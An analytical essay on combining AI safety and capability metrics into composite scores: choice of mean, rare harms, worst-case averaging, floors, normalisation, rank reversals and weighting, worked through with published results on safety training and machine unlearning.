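| Algorithm | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.92% | 4.42% | 23.51% |
| IFPO | 1.13% | 6.00% | 20.94% |

IFPO ranks above GRPO on the published score, a harmonic mean of success rates, by 89.82 to 89.21, and on a geometric mean of success rates, by 90.24 to 89.81. But GRPO ranks higher on a geometric mean of the failure rates in the table (lower is better), with 4.57 to IFPO's 5.22. Measured in percentage points, IFPO's gain in reasoning is larger than its combined losses on unsafe responses and needless refusals, but it is smaller when measured in ratios. GRPO has 19% fewer unsafe responses and 26% fewer needless refusals,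 while IFPO has only 11% fewer reasoning errors.

Before averaging, Wang and colleagues turned the refusal rate into a compliance rate because, they said, the harmonic mean needs components where higher is better. Strictly, higher only needs to be better for all the components or worse for all of them, but counting successes is the right choice for rewarding balance. Leaving the refusal rate as it was would have been much worse, because every extra refusal of a harmless prompt would have raised the score. An untrained version of their system, which refused 23% of harmless prompts, would have scored 45, while IFPO would have scored 16.

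### Rare harms

When harms are rare, eliminating most of them barely raises a mean that counts safe responses. Suppose a model goes from 99% to 99.9% safe while its capability stays at .80. Its unsafe responses fall tenfold, but the arithmetic mean of its safety and capability rises only from .895 to .8995. Raising capability from .80 to .809 instead would have increased the mean by the same amount.

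Wang and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The second stage cut the smallest model's unsafe responses from 4.02% to 1.13%, a fall of 72%, which on its own would have added about 0.75 points to the composite score. It also cut needless refusals from 16.33% to 6.00%. This was a smaller relative fall (63%), but on its own it would have added about 3.3 points.

An arithmetic mean of safety and capability rises by the same amount when the share of safe responses goes from 99% to 99.9% as when it goes from 50% to 50.9%. Whether this is a defect depends on how the harm comes about. Each improvement prevents 9,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests, so if every harmful answer does the same damage, the two should count equally. In that case, an evaluator who thinks the mean undervalues them should put more weight on safety.

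The ratio between two harm rates matters more than the difference when a single harmful answer is enough to do damage. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from a model that is 99% safe, and a 10% chance if the model is 99.9% safe. If the model is 50% or 50.9% safe, they are practically certain to get one.

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios between failure rates count as equal improvements. Engineers often use such a scale when they count nines, so that a failure rate of 1% is two nines and 0.1% is three. But averaging the nines for safety and capability ranks methods the same way as the geometric mean of their failure rates, with the same bias towards methods that do much better on one metric than the other.

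Another option is to average log-odds. The odds of a safe response are the safe rate divided by the unsafe rate, which is 99 for method A, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Swapping successes for failures only changes the sign of the log-odds, so their average is self-dual even though it isn't a power mean. Method A averages 3.40 and method B 3.18, so A ranks first whether the evaluator counts successes or failures.

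The arithmetic mean and the average of log-odds each give the same ranking whether we count harms or safe responses, but they disagree about A and B. The evaluator still has to decide whether points or ratios matter. Near A's scores, one point of safety offsets one point of capability under the arithmetic mean and about nine points of capability under log-odds. The log-odds average is also biased towards uneven methods. A model that is 50% safe and keeps 99.99% of its capability would average 4.61 and beat both A and B.

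### Averaging only the worst responses

An average over all prompts also doesn't show how the harm is spread. One model's responses might all have a harm score of .05, while another's score 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Both models would average .05. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages only the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of prompts, the first model would average .05 and the second would average 1.

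Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied this measure to 11 language models. They gave each model 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and had three other language models, or in some cases the same ones, judge the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. Each kind of harm, h, runs from 0 to 1. The four combine into a single risk score:

L = −log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)]

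The team used the logarithm because the scores bunch together without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, 10 of the 11 models have a worst-5% average between 0.96 and 1. On the logarithmic scale, the same 10 range from 3.5 to 8.4.

Changing the scale can also reverse a ranking. Mistral Large's average harm score over all prompts is lower than DeepSeek's on the scale from 0 to 1 (.413 against .434) but higher on the logarithmic scale (1.322 against 1.296). The logarithm never changes which of two responses is worse, but it gives near-total failures more weight in the average.

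*SHARP* says in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases and in volatility, but its tables show no such pair for the worst cases. Only one of the 55 pairs of models changes order between the average and the worst 5%. In that pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (.449 against .463) and a slightly higher worst-5% figure (3.78 against 3.50). The 95% confidence intervals for the worst-5% figures overlap, so the swap may be chance. Abhishek and colleagues also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek as a reversal, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

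They also describe the models as more spread out in their worst cases than in their averages. This is true if spread is measured by differences, since the worst-5% figures span 6.7 units and the averages span 2.0. But the averages are more spread out if it is measured by ratios, since the highest average is 14 times the lowest and the highest worst-5% figure is 5 times the lowest.

So for these models and prompts, looking at the worst cases makes little difference to the ranking. It could matter more for models whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts. As Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge, refusing to answer lowers this kind of score too.

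### Zeros in a product of losses

A zero in any component gives the worst possible score if a composite multiplies successes, and the best if it multiplies failures. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two losses, so a lower product is better. The forgetting loss is the negative base-10 logarithm of the p-value from a statistical test of whether the treated model's outputs differ from those of a retrained model. It is 0 when the test finds no difference at all. The utility loss is the percentage of the untreated model's utility that the treatment destroys.

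The table shows some of the paper's results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. ETW, the paper's own technique, concentrates unlearning on the most informative words, and SCE unlearns only named entities.

| Model | Forgetting loss | Utility loss (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untreated model* | 20.78 | 0 | 0 |
| *Retrained model* | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
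| ETW | 0.49 | 3.47 | 1.71 |
| NPO | 1.03 | 6.64 | 6.84 |
| SCE | 7.97 | 3.87 | 30.82 |

The untreated model has forgotten nothing, yet it ties with the retrained model and beats all eight techniques in the comparison.

Koh and colleagues use the product to choose the best settings for each technique and to summarise the results, and they report both losses beside it. They don't propose the untreated model as a winner. They recognise that a score near zero can be trivial, so they exclude runs with a forgetting loss above 12 or severe damage to utility. Their main result here doesn't depend on the product, because ETW has both the lowest forgetting loss and the lowest utility loss of the eight techniques.

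The cut-off doesn't always help. When the models have to forget only 1% of the authors, the untreated model's forgetting loss is between 1.8 and 2.9, well below 12. In that test, on a seven-billion-parameter model, the selected run of SCN (which unlearns only nouns) had the same forgetting loss as the untreated model, 2.896, and the same privacy result. Its forgetting strength was .01, compared with .20 and .40 on the two smaller models, so the run probably changed very little. But its utility was 0.28% higher than the untreated model's, so its utility loss was negative and its product was −0.81. This was the best score of any technique in the test, and better than the retrained model's 0.

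When the utility loss is negative, worse forgetting improves the product. SCE scored −12.10 on the same seven-billion-parameter model when forgetting 10% of the authors. Koh and colleagues attribute the negative score to a slight rise in utility and note that SCE's forgetting loss was far too high to count as valid unlearning.

Multiplying measures of success would avoid both problems. If the composite were the p-value times the share of utility kept, the retrained model in the table above would score .99, ETW .31, NPO .09 and the untreated model almost 0.

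In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a product of this kind, called Tug-of-War, to test whether image classifiers have forgotten a category. They measure accuracy on the images to forget, the images to remember and a test set. For each set, they subtract from 1 the difference in accuracy between the treated model and a retrained one, then multiply the three results. An untreated classifier that still recognises every image to forget scores 0 if the retrained classifier recognises none of them.

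### What a floor decides

For language models, Kwon and colleagues use the harmonic mean from Dorna and colleagues' software. They test the same size of Llama model on the same 10% of TOFU authors as in the table above. The untreated model has perfect utility but gets 0.0000 instead of the best possible score.

A harmonic mean divides by each component, so it can't be computed when one of them is zero. The software avoids this by replacing any component below 10^−10 with that value. A method with one zero among three components then scores about 3 × 10^−10. The floor is too small to change any score that an evaluator could distinguish from zero, so it only puts every method with a zero at the bottom, nearly tied.

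A larger floor can change the ranking. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, the untreated model had a privacy score of .10, and an evaluator might reasonably treat anything lower as equally bad. Setting a floor of .10 on every component would raise GradDiff's harmonic mean from .009 to .24 and move it from eighth place to fourth, leaving the top three in the same order.

Even a tiny constant inside a logarithm can matter. Abhishek and colleagues add 10^−6 to 1 − h before taking the logarithm, so a response with the maximum score on one kind of harm gets about 13.8 for it. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 46 prompts, so one such response contributes .30 to a model's worst-5% average, more than the .28 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 10^−9 instead, it would contribute .45.

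Many unsafe rates are zero only because the test set is small. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison on the smallest model, six of the eight methods gave no unsafe responses to the 100 prompts in JBB-Behaviours, one of five safety test sets. The same six methods had unsafe rates ranging from 4% to 54% on WildJailbreak, another of the five. Multiplying the unsafe rates across all five sets would give all six methods a perfect score of zero.

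A method that gives no unsafe responses to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. A common correction is to add one safe and one unsafe response to the counts before computing the rate. Zero unsafe responses out of 100 then becomes 1 out of 102, or about 1%, and zero out of 10,000 becomes about 0.01%, so a method gets a very low estimated failure rate only if the evaluator has run enough prompts to detect a rate that low.

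## Normalisation: rescaling scores before they are combined

A refusal rate, an exam score and a privacy score may all run from 0 to 1, but a gain of .10 can be easy on one of them and nearly impossible on another. Many evaluators therefore rescale the scores before averaging them. The usual rescalings replace each score x with (x − a)/b, but differ in how a and b are set.

| Rescaling | Formula | What it assumes |
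|---|---|---|
| Division by a baseline | x / baseline's score | The same percentage change matters equally on every component |
| Subtracting chance | (x − g)/(1 − g), where g is the score from guessing | A model either knows an answer or guesses at random |
| Min-max | (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | The gap between the worst and best method matters equally on every component |
| Z-score | (x − mean)/standard deviation | One standard deviation among the methods matters equally on every component |

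When each raw score x is rescaled to (x − a)/b, the choice of a doesn't affect the ranking under an arithmetic mean, because subtracting a constant lowers every method's composite by the same amount. The choice of b can change the ranking, because a component with nominal weight w ends up with a weight proportional to w/b on the raw scores. Under a geometric mean, only a can change the ranking, while under a harmonic mean both a and b can.

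### Dividing by a baseline

Suppose method A scores 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for capability, and method B scores 0.5 and 0.6. An evaluator divides each score by the baseline's score on the same metric, then takes the arithmetic mean of each method's two ratios.

- With A as the baseline, B's ratios are .625 and 1.5. They average 1.06, so B beats A, which gets 1.
- With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 1.6 and .67. They average 1.13, so A beats B.

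Each method loses when it serves as the baseline. On the raw scores, A ranks first whenever safety has more than 40% of the weight. Dividing by A's scores gives safety only a third of the weight, because A's capability score is low and dividing by a small number enlarges differences in capability, so B ranks first. Dividing by B's scores gives safety 55% of the weight, so A ranks first. If the ratios are combined with a harmonic mean instead, each method wins when it is the baseline.

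The same thing happens with computer benchmarks. In *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, Amaral (2024) gives invented running times for four programs on an old and a new version of a system. The new version appears 2.6 times faster when the ratios of old time to new time are averaged, but 2.6 times slower when the ratios of new time to old time are averaged. Amaral compares this to averaging the discounts on two items in a shop. Half off a $2 loaf and 10% off a $200 coat average to 30% off, but the saving on the whole bill is $21 out of $202, or about 10%.

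Philip Fleming and John Wallace made this argument in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), which recommends the geometric mean for normalised results. The proof is short. If the baseline's scores are s₀ and c₀, the geometric mean of a method's ratios is

(s/s₀)^w × (c/c₀)^(1−w) = [s^w × c^(1−w)] / [s₀^w × c₀^(1−w)]

The numerator is the method's own geometric mean and the denominator is the baseline's. Since every method has the same denominator, the baseline can't affect the ranking. In the example, A's geometric mean is 1.03 times B's whichever of them is the baseline.

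No other power mean has this property. For a power mean with exponent p, dividing a component by b multiplies its weight by b^(−p), so the weight is unchanged for every b only if p is 0. The arithmetic mean (p = 1) gives more weight to components on which the baseline is weak, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) gives them less. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, dividing by the untreated model's utility, which is below 1, therefore reduces the weight of utility.

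Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He took an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which one program makes up 60% of the work and another 40%:

| Processor | Time on program 1 | Time on program 2 | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
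| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the fastest by the geometric mean, but it takes the longest to run this mix of programs. Smith advised combining the raw times first and dividing by a baseline afterwards, if at all.

Smith is right whenever the components add up to a meaningful total, as running times do. If an evaluator has put harms and benefits into a common unit, dividing each by a baseline only removes that unit. Safety and capability scores usually have no such total, and then we can't use Smith's objection to choose a mean. It still suggests a simpler way to avoid the baseline problem, which is to leave the scores undivided. Nematallah also calls normalising to a baseline unnecessary at best, since it doesn't change rankings under the geometric mean and can distort them under the other two means.

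The choice of baseline strongly affects the ranking in the unlearning comparison. Dividing by the retrained model's scores and taking the arithmetic mean puts 62% of the weight on forgetting, because that model's forgetting score is much lower than its other two. GradDiff then comes first with 1.31, despite its near-zero privacy score, and beats the retrained model, which scores 1 by construction. SimNPO falls from first place to fifth.

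The proof for the geometric mean also requires the same baseline for every method. Nematallah describes evaluations of computer caches that divide each design's multicore result by its single-core result. A faster design can get a lower score because it runs into a bottleneck sooner. Safety researchers make a similar comparison when they report the share of capability each method retains, even though the methods start from different models. A model that drops from .90 to .81 has retained 90% of its capability, and one that stays at .50 has retained 100%. Ranking by retention puts the weaker model first under any mean.

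### Subtracting chance

Random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options per question. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is c = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (c − .25)/.75. This is the chance correction from the first table, with g = .25.

The correction can reverse a ranking based on the geometric mean. For example, method A might score .90 for safety and .40 for capability, while method B scores .70 and .50.

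| | Capability, raw | Geometric mean, raw | Capability above chance | Geometric mean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .40 | .600 | .20 | .424 |
| B | .50 | .592 | .33 | .483 |

B's capability is 1.25 times A's before the correction and 1.67 times A's after it. A's safety is 1.29 times B's in both cases, so A has the higher geometric mean before the correction and B has the higher one after it. The ranking reverses because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, and moving the zero point changes those ratios. Fleming and Wallace's argument therefore applies to the choice of units, but it doesn't resolve where zero should be.

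A still has the higher arithmetic mean, .55 to .52. The correction changes the mean's weights, though, because dividing by .75 makes each point of capability count a third more. The correction would reverse the order if A's lead in safety were between 1 and 1.33 times B's lead in capability.

Subtracting chance is usually right for a multiple-choice test, since 25% accuracy on four-option questions represents no knowledge. But a model that refuses to answer or outputs gibberish can get 0%, which gives a corrected score of −.33, and a geometric mean can't handle negative numbers. Setting negative scores to zero treats a broken model the same as one that guesses at random, which is reasonable for capability.

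Chance also affects safety scores. WMDP, one of the tests in Dorna and colleagues' software, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Lower accuracy h is better here, so an evaluator might use 1 − h as the safety score. A model with no hazardous knowledge would get .75 by guessing. Correcting h for chance before subtracting it from 1 gives (1 − h)/.75, which raises that model's score to 1. Dividing every safety score by the same constant can't change a ranking by the geometric mean. However, a model that refuses every question now gets 1.33, so it appears to have less hazardous knowledge than the model that guessed.

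The theoretical chance level isn't always the right zero either. Random guessing in a membership inference attack should score .5 on the usual measure. But the texts a model never saw may differ in other ways from those it was trained on, so an attack can score above or below .5 even on a model that saw neither set. Dorna and colleagues note that, for this reason, benchmarks often use the retrained model's result instead.

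### Scaling by the methods compared

Min-max scaling and z-scores take a and b from the methods being compared, so they need no baseline or assumptions about guessing. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The same is true of win rates, which count how often one method beats another.

The table below shows the combined scores of the eight unlearning techniques under each rescaling, with ranks in brackets. Each combined score is the arithmetic mean of the rescaled forgetting, privacy and utility scores, with equal nominal weights. The last row shows the weights that each rescaling puts on the raw scores.

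| Method | No rescaling | Divided by retrained model | Min-max | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | .65 (1) | .89 (5) | .76 (1) | .67 (1) |
| RMU | .53 (4) | .88 (6) | .41 (7) | −.34 (7) |
| UNDIAL | .51 (7) | .71 (7) | .47 (6) | −.19 (6) |
| AltPO | .55 (3) | 1.02 (2) | .53 (2) | .13 (2) |
| IdkNLL | .39 (8) | .46 (8) | .36 (8) | −.49 (8) |
| NPO | .52 (5=) | .91 (4) | .52 (3) | .09 (3) |
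| IdkDPO | .52 (5=) | .94 (3) | .50 (4) | .04 (5) |
| GradDiff | .59 (2) | 1.31 (1) | .49 (5) | .09 (4) |
| *Weights (%)* | 33, 33, 33 | 62, 19, 19 | 21, 30, 49 | 25, 27, 49 |

GradDiff ranks second without rescaling, first when scores are divided by the retrained model's scores, fifth under min-max scaling and fourth under z-scores. Min-max scaling and z-scores put about half the weight on utility because the techniques differ least on it. The techniques' forgetting scores range from .08 to .97, but their utility scores range only from .61 to 1.00, so min-max scaling makes one point of utility worth 2.3 points of forgetting.

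Nobody chose that exchange rate, and it can produce strange results. If the untreated and retrained models are included in the comparison, min-max gives the untreated model .37, which is higher than IdkNLL (.36) and RMU (.33), even though RMU was second in the published ranking.

When every method does about equally well on a test, the differences may be mostly noise. The test should then have less influence on the ranking, but min-max scaling and z-scores give it more.

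Min-max scaling works poorly with the geometric and harmonic means. It gives the lowest-scoring method on each component a zero, which makes that method's composite zero. IdkNLL has the lowest forgetting score, GradDiff the lowest privacy score and RMU the lowest utility score, so all three would tie for last. Z-scores can't be used with these means at all, because every component has some methods that score below average, and their z-scores are negative.

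### Removing one method reorders two others

RMU has the lowest utility of the eight, so it sets the bottom of the min-max scale for that component. Without it, the lowest utility is UNDIAL's .78, and the range shrinks from .39 to .22. This reverses the order of two other techniques:

| | With RMU | Without RMU |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO | .527 | .494 |
| NPO | .520 | .513 |

AltPO scores .11 higher than NPO on forgetting and .04 lower on utility, and the two have the same privacy score. NPO therefore ranks higher when a point of utility is worth more than 2.75 points of forgetting. After rescaling, a point of utility is worth 2.3 points of forgetting with RMU in the comparison and 4.0 without it, so removing RMU puts NPO ahead. The ranking also reverses under z-scores, where AltPO leads NPO by .13 to .09 with RMU and trails by .12 to .14 without it.

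Min-max rescaling depends only on the highest and lowest scores on each component, so removing a method that has neither does not change the other methods' rescaled scores. Z-scores depend on every method in the set. If a research group entered five almost identical versions of GradDiff instead of one, the z-scores would put NPO ahead of AltPO, while the min-max scores would not change. This could easily happen on a public leaderboard, where one developer may enter many versions of the same model.

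### Belton and Gear's example

According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), the systematic study of such reversals began with Belton and Gear's article on the analytic hierarchy process. Thomas Saaty had designed the process for choices that involve things that are hard to measure. The decision-maker compares the options in pairs on each criterion, saying how many times better one is than the other. The process turns the answers into scores, divides each score by the total for its criterion so that the scores for that criterion add up to 1, and takes a weighted arithmetic mean of each option's scores.

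Belton and Gear's example has three equally weighted criteria and starts with three options, A, B and C. They then add D, an exact copy of B.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Composite without D | Composite with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | .45 | .37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | .47 | .29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | .08 | .06 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | | .29 |

B ranks first until a copy of it is added, and then A ranks first. The copy raises the total on the first criterion from 11 to 20, but the total on the second only from 11 to 12. A point on the first criterion, where B is strong, is then worth much less than a point on the second, where A is strong. As in the unlearning table, changing the set changes the divisor, and therefore how much a point on one criterion is worth relative to a point on the other.

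Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of the total. The copy doesn't change the highest scores, so B stays first. But *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) recounts that Saaty and Luis Vargas found a case where this version also reverses the ranking. Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose a new option scores 18 on the first criterion and 1 on the other two. B's rescaled score on the first criterion falls from 1 to .5, and A overtakes B, although the new option ranks below both.

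Another repair is to change the weights along with the scale. According to Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, when a new option is added, the new weight times an option's new score must equal the old weight times its old score, up to a common factor. For the unlearning techniques without RMU, this means lowering the nominal weight on utility from 33% to 22% and raising the other two to 39%, which puts AltPO ahead of NPO again. The repair works because it restores the old exchange rates, so an evaluator could get the same ranking by fixing those rates at the start.

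### Are such reversals errors?

*Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dyer, 1990) calls the rankings that the process produces "arbitrary". It traces the problem to the assumption that a decision-maker can set the weights on the criteria without looking at the options. Someone who says that utility matters as much as forgetting may be thinking of utility scores between .61 and 1.00. If the scores run only from .78 to 1.00, the same statement expresses a different preference, so the weights need to change. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella add that a reversal contradicts the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

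Defenders of the process reject that principle as a universal rule. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) retell a story about a woman choosing between two hats in a small town's only shop. She slightly prefers hat a to hat b. Then the clerk finds a second hat identical to a, and she buys b because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat. Saaty and colleagues argue that copies can reduce the value of the thing copied, and that a method which always scores options one at a time can't take this into account.

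They think ranks should sometimes stay fixed, though. They recommend dividing each score by the total when uniqueness matters and by the best option's score when it doesn't. In the second case, the decision-maker keeps dividing by the score of the best option in the original set, so an option added later can score above 1. The existing options keep their order because their scores never change.

*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a middle position, that rank reversals don't invalidate AHP but make it necessary to say when it is suitable. By that test, reversals are hard to defend in a ranking of unlearning techniques. Removing RMU from the comparison doesn't change how well the AltPO and NPO models forget, how much they leak or how well they answer questions, so it shouldn't affect which of the two a developer chooses.

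Suppose an AI company wants to run three safety filters together, so that each catches what the others miss. A copy of a filter it already has would add almost nothing, however good the original. The evaluator should therefore score whole combinations of filters, or add a component to the score for how much each filter contributes to the combination. Min-max scaling and z-scores can't do this, because they change the relative weights of the components without measuring how much the filters overlap.

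Kazibudzki objects instead that the scores in the process are uncertain estimates, so an example that treats them as exact is no evidence of a reversal. In his own example, an option whose true score is .35 ties with two others whose true scores are .25, because the scale for comparing pairs offers only a few whole-number ratios. Uncertainty is a good reason not to make much of AltPO's original lead over NPO, which was only .007, but it doesn't explain the reversal. The ranking in Belton and Gear's example reverses even if every score is exactly right, and the rule that produced it will do no better with noisy scores.

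Saaty and colleagues also object to the multiplicative version of the process, which combines scores by a geometric mean. They point out that 0.5 raised to a small weight can exceed 0.6 raised to a larger one, so a lower score on a less important criterion seems to count for more. This doesn't affect rankings, because a ranking compares two options on the same criterion, with the same weight. They also object, as Smith did about computers, that when the criteria are measurements in a common unit, the right total comes from adding them, not multiplying them.

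Kazibudzki's survey of the dispute also mentions a proof by Jonathan Barzilai and Boaz Golany that no normalisation can prevent reversals in the process. Its users start from comparisons between options, which fix the scores only up to a multiplier, so the scale has to come from something in the set of options. AI evaluators don't have to take the scale from the set of models they compare, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts does so whether or not anyone has tested another model.

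Removing a component can also reverse a ranking, even if every method has the same score on it. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes this to the same link between normalisation and weights. Suppose safety is the average of two tests and counts for half of the composite. Every method scores 1.00 on the second test. Method A scores .60 on the first test and .80 for capability, and method B scores .80 and .68. A leads by .80 to .79. If the evaluator drops the second test because it no longer separates the methods, B leads by .74 to .70. The reversal happens because the first test now determines the whole safety score.

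### Fixed reference points

The remedy for reversals by set is to choose two reference points for each component before looking at the methods. One point, z, gets a score of 0 and the other, t, gets a score of 1:

x′ = (x − z)/(t − z)

Adding or removing a method then can't change the order of the others, whichever mean the evaluator uses.

The simplest way to rescale a score is to use the ends of its theoretical range. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) does this to combine 46 tests of safety, security and privacy for more than 120 language models. One test measures agreement between a model's judgements and people's by a correlation, r, which can range from −1 to 1, and *aiXamine* rescales it to (r + 1)/2. The rescaled score doesn't depend on which models are in the study. But a model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's gets .5, and models with correlations of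 .6 and .8 end up only .1 apart. Much of the scale goes unused because real models are unlikely to score anywhere near the theoretical minimum.

Reference models give the numbers more meaning. For the unlearning table, an evaluator could use these points:

- **Forgetting:** 0 for the untreated model's score (0) and 1 for the retrained model's (.31).
- **Privacy:** 0 for the untreated model's score (.10) and 1 for the retrained model's (1.00).
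- **Utility:** 0 for no utility at all and 1 for the retrained model's score (.99).

Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 also makes sense, because a technique shouldn't get extra credit for seeming to forget more than a model that never saw the data. The arithmetic mean then puts SimNPO first with .86, followed by UNDIAL and RMU (both about .69), NPO (.67), AltPO and IdkDPO (both .65), GradDiff (.60) and IdkNLL (.43). The retrained model scores highest, with 1, and the untreated model lowest, with .33, as they should. Without the cut-off, GradDiff would come first with 1.27.

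Using a retrained model as a fixed point requires a full training run, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Dorna and colleagues could retrain their model because it was small and they controlled its training data. For a large commercial model, the evaluator would need a substitute that is easier to obtain, such as a smaller model or a target that the developer has committed to in advance.

The cut-offs also discard information. Six of the eight techniques tie at 1 on forgetting, and four tie at 0 on privacy. Under a geometric or harmonic mean, those four would all get a composite of zero. As methods improve, more of them will reach the upper limit. The evaluator will then have to choose new cut-offs and rescore the old methods, so a score of .70 from one year may not be comparable with a .70 from another.

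Choosing the reference points still sets an exchange rate between the metrics. Here, one point of forgetting is worth 2.9 points of privacy until forgetting reaches .31, and nothing after that. Someone who disagrees with this rate can propose other reference points, which is harder to do when the rate depends on which methods happened to be in the table.

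## Weights, stated and hidden

Fixed reference points settle the scales, but the evaluator still has to choose weights, and people who accept every measurement may disagree about them. Under a weighted sum, it is easy to check whether the disagreement matters for a given pair of methods. Suppose one method is safer by Δs and the other is more capable by Δc. If safety has weight w, the safer method gains wΔs and loses (1 − w)Δc, so it ranks higher when wΔs is greater than (1 − w)Δc. Solving for w gives

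w > Δc / (Δs + Δc)

The right-hand side is the switching weight. Two people will rank the pair the same way if their weights are both above it or both below it.

In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff scores .97 for forgetting and .79 for utility, while SimNPO scores .32 and 1.00. Leaving privacy out for now, the gaps are .65 and .21, so the switching weight is .21/(.65 + .21), or .24. GradDiff ranks above SimNPO whenever forgetting gets more than 24% of the weight. With equal weights, it leads by .88 to .66.

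Repeating this for every pair shows which of the eight techniques comes first at each weight:

| Weight on forgetting | First place |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | SimNPO |
| 5% to 27% | NPO |
| 27% to 32% | AltPO |
| Above 32% | GradDiff |

GradDiff and SimNPO swap places at a weight of 24%, where NPO ranks above both. AltPO ranks first only within a range of weights about five percentage points wide, so a small change in the weight would move it out of first place.

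A switching weight applies only to the scale used to calculate it. Min-max scaling over the eight techniques raises the switching weight for GradDiff and SimNPO from .24 to .42. An evaluator who gives forgetting 30% of the weight therefore ranks GradDiff above SimNPO on the raw scores but below it on the rescaled ones.

### Swing weighting

The weights in a sum determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls these value trade-offs. Each weight is the value assigned to moving from one end of a component's scale to the other. People still tend to state weights as degrees of importance, but the claim that safety is three times as important as capability has no definite meaning until someone specifies the amounts of each being compared.

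UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates the difference with a family choosing a car. Safety matters greatly to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it can't help them choose.

Swing weighting is the usual way to get weights of the right kind from people:

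1. For each component, write down the worst and best levels under consideration.
2. Imagine a method at the worst level on everything. Choose the one component you would most like to raise to its best level, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Give each other swing points in proportion. A swing worth half as much gets 50.
4. Divide each component's points by the total.

The question in the second step goes back to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) quotes the book and half a dozen later authors who make the same point.

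In the earlier example, safety scores range from 40 to 95 and capability scores from 70 to 72. An evaluator might give the safety swing 100 rating points and the capability swing 5, which makes the weights on the rescaled scores about 95% and 5%. Dividing by the ranges of 55 and 2 gives 1.8 rating points for each point of safety and 2.5 for each point of capability. The evaluator therefore values a point of capability more than a point of safety, though anyone who read the 5% as a measure of importance would conclude the opposite.

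Suppose a model with a capability score of 50 joins the comparison, widening the capability range from 2 points to 22. If each capability point keeps the same value, the full range is now worth 55, and capability's weight rises from 5% to 35%. An evaluator who keeps the 5% weight unintentionally makes each capability point count for less relative to safety. This is why removing RMU reversed the order of AltPO and NPO under min-max scaling.

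People don't reliably adjust their weights for how much each component varies. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on three ways of asking for weights. When people stated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the ranges, although in theory they should have. Parnell and Trainor's students at the US Military Academy said they understood swing weights, but went back to importance as soon as they weighted something familiar. Parnell and Trainor therefore have a group place each component in a grid, with importance along the top and range of variation down the side, before anyone gives a number. This prevents a component that is very important but hardly varies from getting more weight than one that is high on both.

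Alternatively, the evaluator can ask about the range between two fixed reference points, which the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls a global scale. The evaluator can then ask for weights once and keep them. The reference points should still be levels that people can picture. Few people could say whether they would rather improve a model from 0 to 100% safe or from 0 to 100% capable, since they have never had to choose between such models.

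### Weights from consequences

Evaluators can also derive weights from what happens when people use the model. Suppose a share p of requests is malicious, each harmful answer does damage H, and each helpful answer to a legitimate request is worth B. Let s be the share of malicious requests that the model handles safely and c the share of legitimate requests that it answers well. The expected value of a request is

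(1 − p)Bc − pH(1 − s) = pHs + (1 − p)Bc − pH

The last term is the same for every method, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of safety and capability, with weights pH and (1 − p)B. If one request in 1,000 is malicious and a harmful answer does 1,000 times as much damage as a helpful answer does good, the weights are almost equal, at B and 0.999B.

Other assumptions give very different weights. The table shows safety's share of the total.

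| Malicious requests | H = 10B | H = 1,000B | H = 100,000B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
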